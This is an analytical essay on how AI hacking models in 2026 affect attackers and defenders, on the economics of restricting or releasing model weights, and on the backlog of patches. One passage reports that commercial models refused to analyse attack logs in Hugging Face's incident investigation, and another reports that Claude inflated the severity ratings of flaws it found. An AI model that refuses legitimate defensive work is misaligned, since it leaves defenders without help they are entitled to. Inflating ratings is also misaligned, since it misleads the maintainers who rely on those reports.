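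However, spies have reason to be careful with these tools, because they often want to stay in a network for months and an agent that tries everything in quick succession is likely to set off alarms. Lacking one particular model rarely prevents a leading intelligence service from carrying out an attack. A poorer service with few specialists is in much the same position as a criminal group.

#### Organised criminals

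A criminal group that can't do part of an intrusion itself has to recruit someone who can or buy what it needs. A model can replace some of these recruits and suppliers. According to Greig, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, warned that tools like Artex let smaller groups run several intrusion campaigns at once, at a scale they could not manage before. Groups still have to persuade victims to pay and then launder the money, so their income won't grow as fast as the number of break-ins.

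These groups were mainly short of skilled labour, and they don't need the best model to relieve that shortage. The security company XBOW found in August that cheaper models could complete moderately complex hacking tasks that they had failed at six months earlier. Albert Ziegler, its head of AI, told Johnson that the important change was that these models had become good enough to be worth using at their price, not that they were catching up with the frontier.

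Low prices also let attackers run a model several times on the same target. XBOW reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws in its tests and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. If runs were independent, three runs of a model that misses 40% would together miss 6.4% (0.4³), less than one run of GPT-5.5. Repetition helps less than this because a model tends to miss the same difficult flaws each time, but a criminal with many possible victims can choose ones with easier flaws.

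#### Amateurs

Amateurs stand to gain the most, because they start with almost no skill or resources. The FBI warned that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Amateurs have no expert colleagues and usually can't afford to hire an expert, buy an exploit or run a huge open-weight model, so the lack of a usable model can be what prevents an attack.

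The public evidence is weakest for amateurs. The FBI did not say that beginners carried out either of the campaigns it described in detail, and Microsoft attributed one of them to a state. Some beginners may be succeeding without anyone identifying them. Others probably get caught, or give up when the model gets stuck and they can't tell why. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, advises companies that attackers they once dismissed as low-risk may now be more dangerous. That caution is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how many such attackers there are.

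### Whether attackers need better tools

Most criminals may have little use for a model as good as Mythos Preview. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argued in September that attackers had no need to create zero-days because flaws known for years were keeping them "well fed". He had seen no increase in zero-day use, and he thought criminals wanted easy money and avoided extra work until forced to do it. Woodward and Rogoyski had similarly concluded in August that the campaigns they reviewed relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and that AI did not yet get attackers into organisations that had fixed these weaknesses.

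Sanabria also doubts that test scores reflect real ability. He was discussing an index from the consultancy Booz Allen that tests whether models can find flaws in programs without seeing the source code and take over a Windows network. By his reading, only Mythos and GPT-6 Astra took over the network reliably, though the open-weight GLM-5.2 sometimes did. He assumed that nobody was defending the network and noted that Booz Allen had left out the costs, which might put attackers off if they ran to tens of thousands of dollars.

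Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in AISI's later tests were cheap, which largely answers the point about cost, at least for weak targets. The tests don't answer the point about defenders, because AISI's networks had no security team either, and a noisy agent might do much worse against people watching for it.

The argument about old flaws is mostly right about exploits, but it leaves out the work of finding targets. An old flaw is useful only to an attacker who knows which organisations still have it, and finding them used to take a lot of human labour. AI reduces that labour, so attackers can gain a lot from it without any zero-days. Martin reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because of the scale at which attackers can now find and exploit flaws that organisations have long tolerated.

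This supports the fourth premise but weakens the case for restricting the best models. If the main gain is cheaper labour, criminals can already get it from DeepSeek.

Restrictions matter more when the attacker can't choose an easier victim. A ransomware gang that fails to break into one company can try another, but a spy agency that wants a particular ministry's files has to get into that ministry. If the ministry has fixed its old flaws, the agency may need a new exploit. The best closed models can now get through better defences than those Woodward and Rogoyski had in mind. On 1 December, after two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

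#### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had made a bolder sceptical argument early in the autumn. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in danger. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that he thought had reached the same level as Mythos and that had been available for over a month without much visible effect.

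A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws and a rise in reported hacks followed, in what some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim, but admitted that he was nervous about it and no expert in security. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability without predicting disaster.

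Lambert still saw a large difference between technology companies working much harder and public infrastructure failing. He pointed to the exploit Epoch AI built for Firefox with GLM-5.3. It could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious website, but an attacker would have to set up the site and get people to visit it.

The release of GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what an open release in April would have done. GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. More importantly, it appeared after selected defenders had spent months using Mythos to look for flaws. In April, software makers had fixed almost none of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, so an open release then could have done more damage. A month is also a short time to judge, since companies often discover intrusions late.

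Events after his essay fit his prediction of an acceleration fairly well. In November the NCSC saw more attacks that exploited familiar weaknesses, and neither the NCSC nor the FBI reported that AI had brought down essential services.

### One restricted model, three attackers

Suppose a developer has a restricted model that can write new exploits overnight, and refuses it to a state service, a ransomware group and a lone beginner. The best open-weight model can exploit known flaws but can't yet write new exploits reliably, which is roughly how things stood in autumn 2026. Each attacker has two targets. The easy one is a small firm that never fixed an old flaw, and the hard one is a well-maintained company that the attacker can enter only with a new exploit.

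| Attacker | What the refusal costs against the easy target | What it costs against the hard target |
|---|---|---|
| State service | Nothing; its staff or an open model can do the job | Time, because specialists have to write the exploit |
| Ransomware group | Very little; an open model in a free harness will do | Money for an exploit or a specialist |
| Lone beginner | A little; a cheaper model may need more attempts | Probably the whole attack |

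If a specialist needs three weeks to write an exploit by hand, a state service with ten specialists still produces about three a week. An AI model's refusal to help reduces the number of hard targets the service can attack but doesn't protect any one of them for long.

If an exploit for the hard target costs $200,000 and the ransomware group expects to make $100,000 from the attack, it will choose another victim. The refusal then protects the well-maintained company but not the small firm. The group might also use an open model to build a far cheaper exploit from a published fix, as Lee did with Firefox.

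When a model refuses to write an exploit, amateurs lose more ability than states or organised criminals do, but they would probably have done less damage. There are far more potential amateur attackers than intelligence services, though, and a few may have a grudge against a hospital or a power company. Refusals work against amateurs until an open-weight model can write the exploit too.

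## How much a delay is worth

A developer that refuses hackers a model may only delay them. The value of the delay depends on who has to wait and what defenders do in the meantime. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". A new level of ability is expensive to reach but quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce, so attempts to contain it permanently become more intrusive and less effective. Toner would accept some restrictions to lengthen the buffer, but mainly wants society to use it to strengthen its defences. She concedes that it may be too short.

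Restriction also delays defenders. A hospital or a volunteer software project that can't get the restricted model may wait longer for a substitute than a spy agency, because it won't steal one and may not have the hardware to run one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares these waits using a mathematical model of welfare.

### Random waits and constant rates

Commey considers sophisticated attackers, who will work to find a substitute for a restricted model, and defenders denied access to the model, who also need a substitute. Opportunistic attackers, roughly the amateurs of the previous section, mostly use whatever is easy to get.

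Nobody knows when a given attacker will find an adequate substitute, so Commey treats the date as random and assumes that the chance of finding one is the same every day. The annual rate is λ_S for sophisticated attackers and λ_D for excluded defenders. At a rate of 2 a year, the chance on any one day is 2/365, or about 0.55%. The chance of going a whole year without finding one is (1 − 2/365)^365, or about 13.5%, which is very nearly e^(−2), where e is roughly 2.718. In general, the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years, or six months at a rate of 2.

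An attacker with several routes to a substitute stops waiting as soon as one works. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose open weights arrive at a rate of 2 a year, while theft of the weights and access through a careless vendor each have a rate of 0.5. The total is 3 a year, so the average wait is four months. If the developer completely closes the theft and vendor routes, the rate falls to 2 and the average wait rises to only six months. Closing the open-weight route alone would lengthen the wait to a year, but another company controls that route.

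### Who gains from restriction, and who gains from release

Commey first calculates how long each group has the capability under restriction. Commey sets the discount rate ρ at 0.35 a year, so access a year from now is worth about 70% of access today. A group with rate λ gets λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years of access. This rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over excluded defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

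Commey's baseline rates for getting a substitute, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At these rates, attackers get an average of 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, a difference of a little over two months. Defenders would still get a substitute first about 42% of the time.

One can also ask what an immediate release would change by a particular date. Suppose the model adds an amount q to what an actor can do. Release gives the actor all of q for certain. Under restriction, the actor has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). The difference is e^(−λt), so release adds q·e^(−λt) of expected capability. After one year, if the model is equally useful to everyone, Commey's rates give these results:

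| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 0.39q |
| Excluded defenders | 50% | 0.50q |
| Amateurs | Close to zero | Nearly all of q |

Release therefore adds more to the excluded defenders than to the sophisticated attackers, because more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. Commey gives two counterexamples. If defenders find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 against the attackers' 0.2, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release can add more to attackers even when they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders.

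### Finishing before the attackers

Project Glasswing was meant to give selected defenders a head start. In Commey's version of such a defender-first window, the weights are released to everyone after τ years. The model protects nobody until the defenders have used it to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. The time this takes is random, with rate μ, and the defenders must finish before the attackers acquire a substitute and before the public release.

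At any moment during the window, either the defenders finish, at rate μ, or the attackers acquire a substitute, at rate λ_S. The chance that one of these happens within the window is 1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ). When one does, the chance that it is the defenders finishing is μ/(μ + λ_S). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a real head start:

μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

For example, with a six-month window and an attacker rate of 2 a year, defenders who need three months on average (μ = 4) succeed 63% of the time. Those who need two years (μ = 0.5) succeed 14% of the time.

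Extending the window helps little. If the developer never released the model, the fast defenders' chance would rise only to 67% and the slow ones' to 20%, because attackers would still find substitutes elsewhere. If the slow defenders cut their average time to install fixes from two years to one, their chance would rise to 26% even with the original six-month window. Under these assumptions, a developer that wants to help slow defenders should pay for engineers to install fixes before it considers extending the window.

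The formula covers one typical defender who has been given the model. It leaves out everyone who wasn't given it, and it assumes that the fixes work and that no defender leaks the model.

### Why this doesn't show that release is better

Faster substitution by attackers weakens the case for restriction, but the case for release also depends on amateurs, who gain the most from release. Suppose each unit of capability lets a sophisticated attacker do as much harm as it lets a defender prevent. Using the one-year figures above, release then adds 0.50q of protection and 0.39q of harm from sophisticated attackers. The 0.11q margin disappears if amateurs do more than about 11% as much harm with each unit as sophisticated attackers do.

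Releasing the weights is also permanent, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Commey models the lasting harm as a one-time loss.

In the simplest version of the welfare model, where harm grows in proportion to capability, restriction prevents a share ρ/(λ_S + ρ) of the discounted harm that sophisticated attackers could do with the model. That share is 27% at Commey's baseline λ_S, 15% at a λ_S of 2 a year, and 64% at 0.2 a year. As λ_S rises, this benefit shrinks and the costs to defenders matter more. Commey proves that release overtakes controlled access at no more than one value of λ_S. There may be no such value, because severe misuse by amateurs can make control better at any rate, and large benefits from open access can make release better even if sophisticated attackers never find a substitute.

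These percentages probably understate what a delay was worth in April 2026. They are based on the assumption that an attacker does the same harm in every month of access, but an attacker could have done far more harm in the first months, when most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

Restriction does nothing to constrain a state that already has an adequate substitute. Commey shows that open release with safeguards is then better if its yearly net gain exceeds ρ times the permanent, one-time loss. The net gain is the harm defenders prevent plus other benefits, minus the harm amateurs do. If the loss were 100 units and ρ were 0.35, for example, release would need to gain more than 35 units a year.

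#### Which policy wins

Commey compares four policies in a fuller version, in which large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best policy depends mainly on how much damage amateurs would do:

| Misuse by amateurs | Best policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Open weights with minimal restrictions | Safeguards have little to deter and hinder legitimate work |
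| Moderate | Open weights with safeguards | Experts can remove the safeguards, but many casual users won't |
| High | A defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | Delay reduces harm, but broad access later helps defence |
| Severe, with sophisticated attackers slow to find substitutes | Controlled access | There is much misuse to prevent, and restriction still holds back the experts |

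In the baseline case, the defender-first window narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards, scoring −1.067 against −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, but Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to test, not probabilities. With wider ranges for the inputs, open weights with safeguards came first in 33.4% and controlled access in 32.3%.

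The baseline also assumes that open weights bring substantial benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control. Added up over time and discounted, these benefits give safeguarded open weights an advantage of about 0.74 over controlled access, more than twice the difference between their final scores. Without them, controlled access would come first, still at −1.459, while safeguarded open weights would fall to about −1.86 and no window of up to two years would score above −1.56. People who value open models for reasons other than security may reasonably count those benefits. But Commey's ranking depends largely on them, and the speed with which attackers can switch to substitutes doesn't by itself establish that openness improves security.

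### When the release date is predictable

The most important route to a substitute is waiting for open-weight models, which have trailed closed ones by a fairly steady four to seven months on hacking tests. An attacker waiting for one to catch up therefore has little chance of getting it in the first few weeks and a very good chance by the end of the year. A constant rate describes this poorly, because it implies that an attacker with an average wait of six months has a 15% chance of finding a substitute in the first month, and that one who has already waited five months is no closer than on the first day.

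Suppose everybody knows that an equivalent open-weight model will appear in exactly six months. The chance that selected defenders finish in time changes as follows:

| How attackers get a substitute | Defenders who need 3 months on average | Defenders who need 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| At a random time, after 6 months on average | 63% | 14% |
| In exactly 6 months, with no other route | 86% | 22% |
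| In exactly 6 months, or sooner by other routes with a combined rate of 1 a year | 73% | 18% |

Predictability helps defenders because it removes the early arrivals, but it also makes the lesser routes more important. With those routes open, an attacker has a 39% chance of getting the capability before the six months are up. If the developer closes them, that chance falls to zero. The average wait rises by only about 1.3 months, so the average understates the value of better security.

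A known date also changes what release adds. Before the date, an immediate release gives almost all of q to anyone without another route, but afterwards it adds nothing for anyone who can use the open-weight equivalent. Many amateurs can use it by paying a hosting company to run it, so Commey's suggestion that their rate may be close to zero doesn't hold if comparable open models keep appearing. Restriction may delay these amateurs, too, by months rather than years, unless the open model lacks the skill in question.

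Not everyone can use new weights on the day they appear. Moonshot, for example, recommended at least 64 accelerator chips to run Kimi K3. Commey tested delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use. In those tests, immediate release with safeguards did better than a period of early access for defenders only when defenders put the weights to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

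#### A rival model with no substitutes

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case of predictability. In its game, a developer chooses how many weeks defenders get a new model before everyone else. Until the general release, attackers have only the previous generation, and they can't get anything better through theft, a leak or a rival's release.

Defenders must detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Attackers only need to detect the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each step has some chance of succeeding each week. With the chances estimated for Mythos Preview, attackers take about seven weeks on average for a single flaw, and defenders take about ten. If attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they need nearly 12 weeks, so the patch usually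 ships first, though many users will not have installed it by the time an exploit exists.

This explains why giving everyone a better model can leave defenders little better off. Both sides speed up, but attackers still finish first and users install patches no faster. In the game, attacks became more frequent across five generations of models released to everyone, while defenders' welfare barely changed. Defenders did much better when they got the newest model before everyone else.

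For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best window of early access for defenders is 24 weeks in a game with two flaws and 12 weeks in a game with one. The window depends on how much is lost by delay, which they could not measure. A panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, supplied the weekly chances of success. When the researchers varied those chances to reflect the panel's disagreements, some early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which pair of successive models they compared.

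That is good support for giving defenders a head start, provided attackers can't get the new model during it. This condition is optimistic, since a group got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Commey's calculation includes such leaks but spreads the arrival of open weights too evenly over time. The combined case in the last row of the table, with a known date and some leakage before it, is closer to what happened in 2026 than either model alone.

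### Shared routes and partial substitutes

Commey also assumes that the two groups' waits are independent, but a new open-weight model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Suppose that open weights arrive at a rate of 2 a year for both groups, and that other routes add 1 a year for attackers and 0.2 for defenders. If the waits were independent, attackers would get a substitute first 58% of the time. With the shared route, both groups get one at the same time in 62.5% of cases, and attackers get one first in only 31%. Each group's averages stay the same, so Commey's formulas for access and for the effect of release still hold, but sharing the route changes how often one side has the capability while the other doesn't.

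Defenders can use an open model as a substitute for a commercial one. When the AI hosting company Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse logs containing real attack commands. According to Commey, the company's team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Routes can also depend on one another. In the earlier illustration, closing two lesser routes lengthened the average wait from four months to six. If one of those routes were distillation, closing it might also slow the open-weight developers who rely on it. If this reduced their rate from 2 to 1.5 a year, the average wait would become eight months, and simply adding the rates would understate the value of the developer's efforts.

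A substitute may also match only some of a restricted model's skills, as Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits showed, so it is better to estimate a separate wait for each skill. Suppose that substitutes for 70% of the model's usefulness arrive at a rate of 2 a year, and substitutes for the other 30% at a rate of 0.5 a year. After a year, release adds 0.28q. An analyst who counted the partial substitute as adequate would calculate 0.14q, and one who counted only a complete substitute would calculate 0.61q.

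### The older argument about disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) addressed an earlier version of Commey's question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after OpenAI had delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2. They asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and argued that the answer depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether each side can put it to use. Commey expresses these considerations as rates.

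Shevlane and Dafoe expected that publication would most help attackers who can apply the knowledge but can't discover it themselves. If a hacking model's weights were published, these would be groups that can run a large model but can't train one, such as rich ransomware gangs and the intelligence services of smaller states. They also warned against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers, who are the hardest to hold back.

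Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers who expect somebody else to publish the same work soon should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than draw the common conclusion that holding back is pointless. Commey counts rivals' releases among the routes that make λ_S high, which is right for predicting what one company's restriction will achieve. But if every company reasons this way, each will treat the others' releases as unavoidable and add its own.

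Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from computer security applied to AI, because much AI misuse exploits people's trust in, say, a familiar voice, which engineers can't patch. This objection applies less to a model that breaks into computers, because engineers can often patch the flaws it exploits. But each patch removes only one flaw, and the model can keep finding others.

Software researchers had already studied how long to keep a single flaw secret. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a protected period in which a vendor can prepare a patch before a coordinator publishes the flaw. The best period gives the vendor enough time to write the patch while still making it hurry. The industry settled on about 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) adds that disclosure can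 be the best policy only when hackers need few resources to search for zero-days, a condition that AI makes more common. AI has not yet noticeably changed the time vendors take to fix reported flaws, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that both disclosures and patches increase attacks in the short run.

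Commey's version replaces the attackers' search for the flaw with their search for a substitute, and the vendor's patch with the defenders' deployment. But Commey's defenders work at the same rate however long the window is, whereas Arora and colleagues' vendors respond to the deadline. Anthropic gave no public release date when it announced Mythos Preview. Its partners knew they had a head start, but not how long it would last.

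## Whether defenders use the time

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing began searching their software with Mythos Preview in April 2026, about seven months before anyone could download a model as good at breaking into simulated networks. Over the year, companies, software maintainers and outside analysts published figures showing that defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them.

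### From a finding to an installed fix

After a model reports a flaw, somebody has to check that it is real, judge how serious it is and write to the software's maintainers. The maintainers prepare a fix, test that it breaks nothing else and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the new version, which large companies usually test on their own systems first.

Finding the flaw used to be the slow part. By late May Anthropic was writing that the limit had moved to checking, reporting and fixing what the model found. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, break the work down into costs. Generating candidate reports costs C_G, checking them C_V, preparing fixes and tests C_R, and the maintainers' own review and release work C_T. If a model produces N candidates and a share π of them are genuine, each accepted fix costs:

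(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N · π)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate vulnerabilities for $20,000, and 90% are genuine. Checking each candidate takes two hours at $100 an hour, or $200,000 in all. Fixing, reviewing and releasing takes ten hours for each of the 900 genuine ones, or $900,000 in all at the same rate. Each accepted fix then costs about $1,244. If the model were free, that would fall by only $22. If maintainers could fix, review and release in half the time, it would fall by $500.

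### What Glasswing fixed

In the first month, most of the Glasswing partners each found hundreds of serious flaws. Together, the partners found more than ten thousand. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

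Mozilla reported that it fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and rated 180 of them high severity. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in an earlier search. Mozilla could fix so many because it already had paid engineers and a system for testing, sorting and releasing fixes, and it built the model into that system.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, but progress there was much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted the reports and fixes up to 22 May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, repeated the count for the security company VulnCheck nearly five months into Glasswing.

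| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May | Nearly five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the model thought it had found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,545 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's public ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

According to the dashboard, between the two dates the model found about 3,100 more candidates, Anthropic reported about 950, and maintainers fixed roughly 320, or about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need another year and a half to work through the reports they had already received. More than 23,000 candidates had not reached them.

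Most of the findings seem to be real. By May, outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as genuine, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Garrity found a wider gap in the ledger, where Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and maintainers agreed for 51.3%. Inflated ratings make it harder for maintainers with many reports and little time to choose where to start.

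Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average presumably leaves out the other 455, so the true average is probably much longer.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of checked findings are genuine, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings from the ledger, more than maintainers had fixed. This isn't strong evidence, since rejecting a report takes less time than repairing the software. Withdrawn and duplicate findings made up 9% of the ledger, about what Anthropic's rate would predict, though the share could rise as maintainers work through the rest. Garrity's criticism of the bookkeeping is better supported, because the number of fixes, the most important figure, differs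 by a factor of two between Anthropic's ledger and its dashboard. He also found 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that some findings sat in the queue long enough for others to discover them.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, but that doesn't justify totals that don't match.

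### What OpenAI's programmes fixed

OpenAI's figures are much larger but can't be compared with Glasswing's, because they include findings of every severity and come mostly from customers checking their own code. Between March and June, its Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases. OpenAI reported that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed and that automatic checks had counted over 500,000 more.

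Anthropic saw the same difference between its own products. Companies used Claude Security, a scanning tool then running on the public model Claude Opus 4.7, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is five times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's scans by the end of the summer. Anthropic says this is because companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a confidential reporting process. The flaws companies fixed may have been less serious, but the number fixed seems to have depended more on who did the repairs than on which model found the flaws.

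In June OpenAI began giving volunteer maintainers more help. Its Patch the Planet programme sends security engineers to check the findings and help write patches and tests, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that in the first week the company found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. It also describes maintainers who were already overworked and now had to sort real flaws from plausible false ones.

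Defenders sometimes patch a flaw just before others can exploit it. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that awards prizes for hacking software, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had helped find. Contestants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. If the patch was the reason, it blocked several exploits that were ready to use.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

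Patch the Planet also led to the most serious disclosure of the autumn, which concerned PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In August, researchers at the security company Calif, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a flaw that let an attacker take over a web server. Another company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second critical one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition that then worked for two months. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters to block attacks on sites that hadn't yet installed the fixes.

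The plan was to keep everything secret until 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October and then release the fixes to everyone at once. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, thought the discovery was a model of cooperation but that the cooperation broke down at disclosure.

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Dan Lorenc, whose company distributes ready-made copies of PHP, gives his account. On the Friday before the release, one of the original researchers told him that something was coming. That night his team in effect asked a frontier model to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and it found the same problem. Lorenc later shipped fixed copies early, and the vulnerability became public more than six hours before the planned release. Amazon reported that attacks had begun on 17 October, the day after Lorenc first heard. It is unclear whether those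 attackers had heard a rumour or done their own search.

Cloudflare turned on its filters at 03:02 UTC on the Wednesday, 11 hours before the planned release, and had already detected some attacks. Governments in Europe and elsewhere took sites offline, as did many small publishers and forums, according to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). The Internet Archive went down briefly. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said staff had worked overnight, using Claude to write fixes for the Archive's older versions of PHP and locally run models to simulate attacks on them.

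*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) mentions other incidents in October: leaks of data from public schools, break-ins at public companies and trouble at platforms for software developers. But it also reports that many organisations had reduced the danger and avoided massive harm, and quotes OpenAI's statement that, as far as the company knew, AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did.

On balance, October looks like a partial success for the defenders. Some of them knew about the flaws in August, and attackers seem to have learned of them in mid-October, so the defenders who knew had about two months to prepare. Without that time, there would have been no fix to install or filter to switch on. But most website owners had at most a day's warning. Lorenc's experience also suggests that a flaw now stays secret only until someone thinks to look for it, because a vague hint and one night of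 computing were enough to find the flaw again.

OpenAI drew up a five-stage plan for later cases, under which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The plan doesn't stop an outsider from finding the same flaw independently.

### More patches than people can install

Software makers released fixes faster than ever before. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, a record at the time. Its October release fixed 1,413, including one that attackers were already using (Kovacs (2026), *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). A week later Oracle fixed 1,209 flaws and rated 95 of them critical (Kovacs (2026), *Oracle Patches Over 1,200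 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU*).

One would hope to see this if defenders were using their time, but attackers can also learn from it where to look. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Many organisations don't aim to install updates that quickly. In a 2025 British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

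Money helps defenders patch quickly. Bank of America, for example, brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. But patching in haste is risky, because an update that nobody has tested properly can stop the system it was supposed to protect. The mid-November outages hit Microsoft, Apple, American banks, the US aviation authority and the NSA's classified network. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, all of these organisations denied that hackers were responsible, and in most cases an upgrade or a fix had gone wrong. Some of those upgrades may have had nothing to do with security, but a hospital manager who saw these outages would still have had a reason to wait before installing the next urgent patch.

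Even a serious flaw can often wait to be patched if the organisation doesn't expose the affected program to the internet. Chuck Davis argued in Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* that the October threats were real, but that defenders can't decide what to do first when every critical flaw is presented as an emergency.

The flood of patches prompted by AI may ease. On 9 November The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system, saw signs of a peak. Software that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a thorough search should eventually find fewer. But programmers keep adding new code, and better models find flaws that earlier ones missed. On 17 November news broke of another serious flaw, this time in the programming language Java.

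### Organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish leading-edge from trailing-edge organisations by how they treat security. Leading-edge organisations, such as Google, have large security teams and can change their defences quickly. Trailing-edge organisations rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Besides the figure on updates, they cite the same British survey's findings that 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

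Murphy and Stone think this neglect used to be a fairly reasonable bet. Intrusions needed skilled people, there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, and many companies weren't worth the trouble. An attacker who expects to succeed one time in ten and pays $5,000 in labour per attempt needs victims worth at least $50,000 to break even. If an AI agent makes the attempt for $100 at the same odds, the break-even point falls to $1,000, so a small company can become worth attacking without having changed anything.

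AI also helps people write exploits faster, which leaves less time to install each patch. So a company that catches up with today's best practice may still be too slow. Murphy and Stone expected most trailing-edge organisations to spend more only after an attack had hurt them. They wrote before Mythos Preview existed, but their account fits well with the NCSC's judgement in November 2026 that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-driven attacks it had seen.

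Glasswing helps these organisations indirectly. A dental practice that uses Firefox and a large company's cloud email gets many of the fixes without doing anything. But it doesn't get them for a booking system that a local contractor wrote in 2014, or for software whose maker has stopped issuing updates. The Internet Archive had staff who could write their own fixes for old versions of PHP, but a school district with an old website generally has no one who can do that.

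Many users also depend on volunteers for updates. Before the October release, the PHP Foundation warned that one volunteer-run download service would have no updates that day, and urged its users to switch to another source. The volunteer managed to provide the updates after all.

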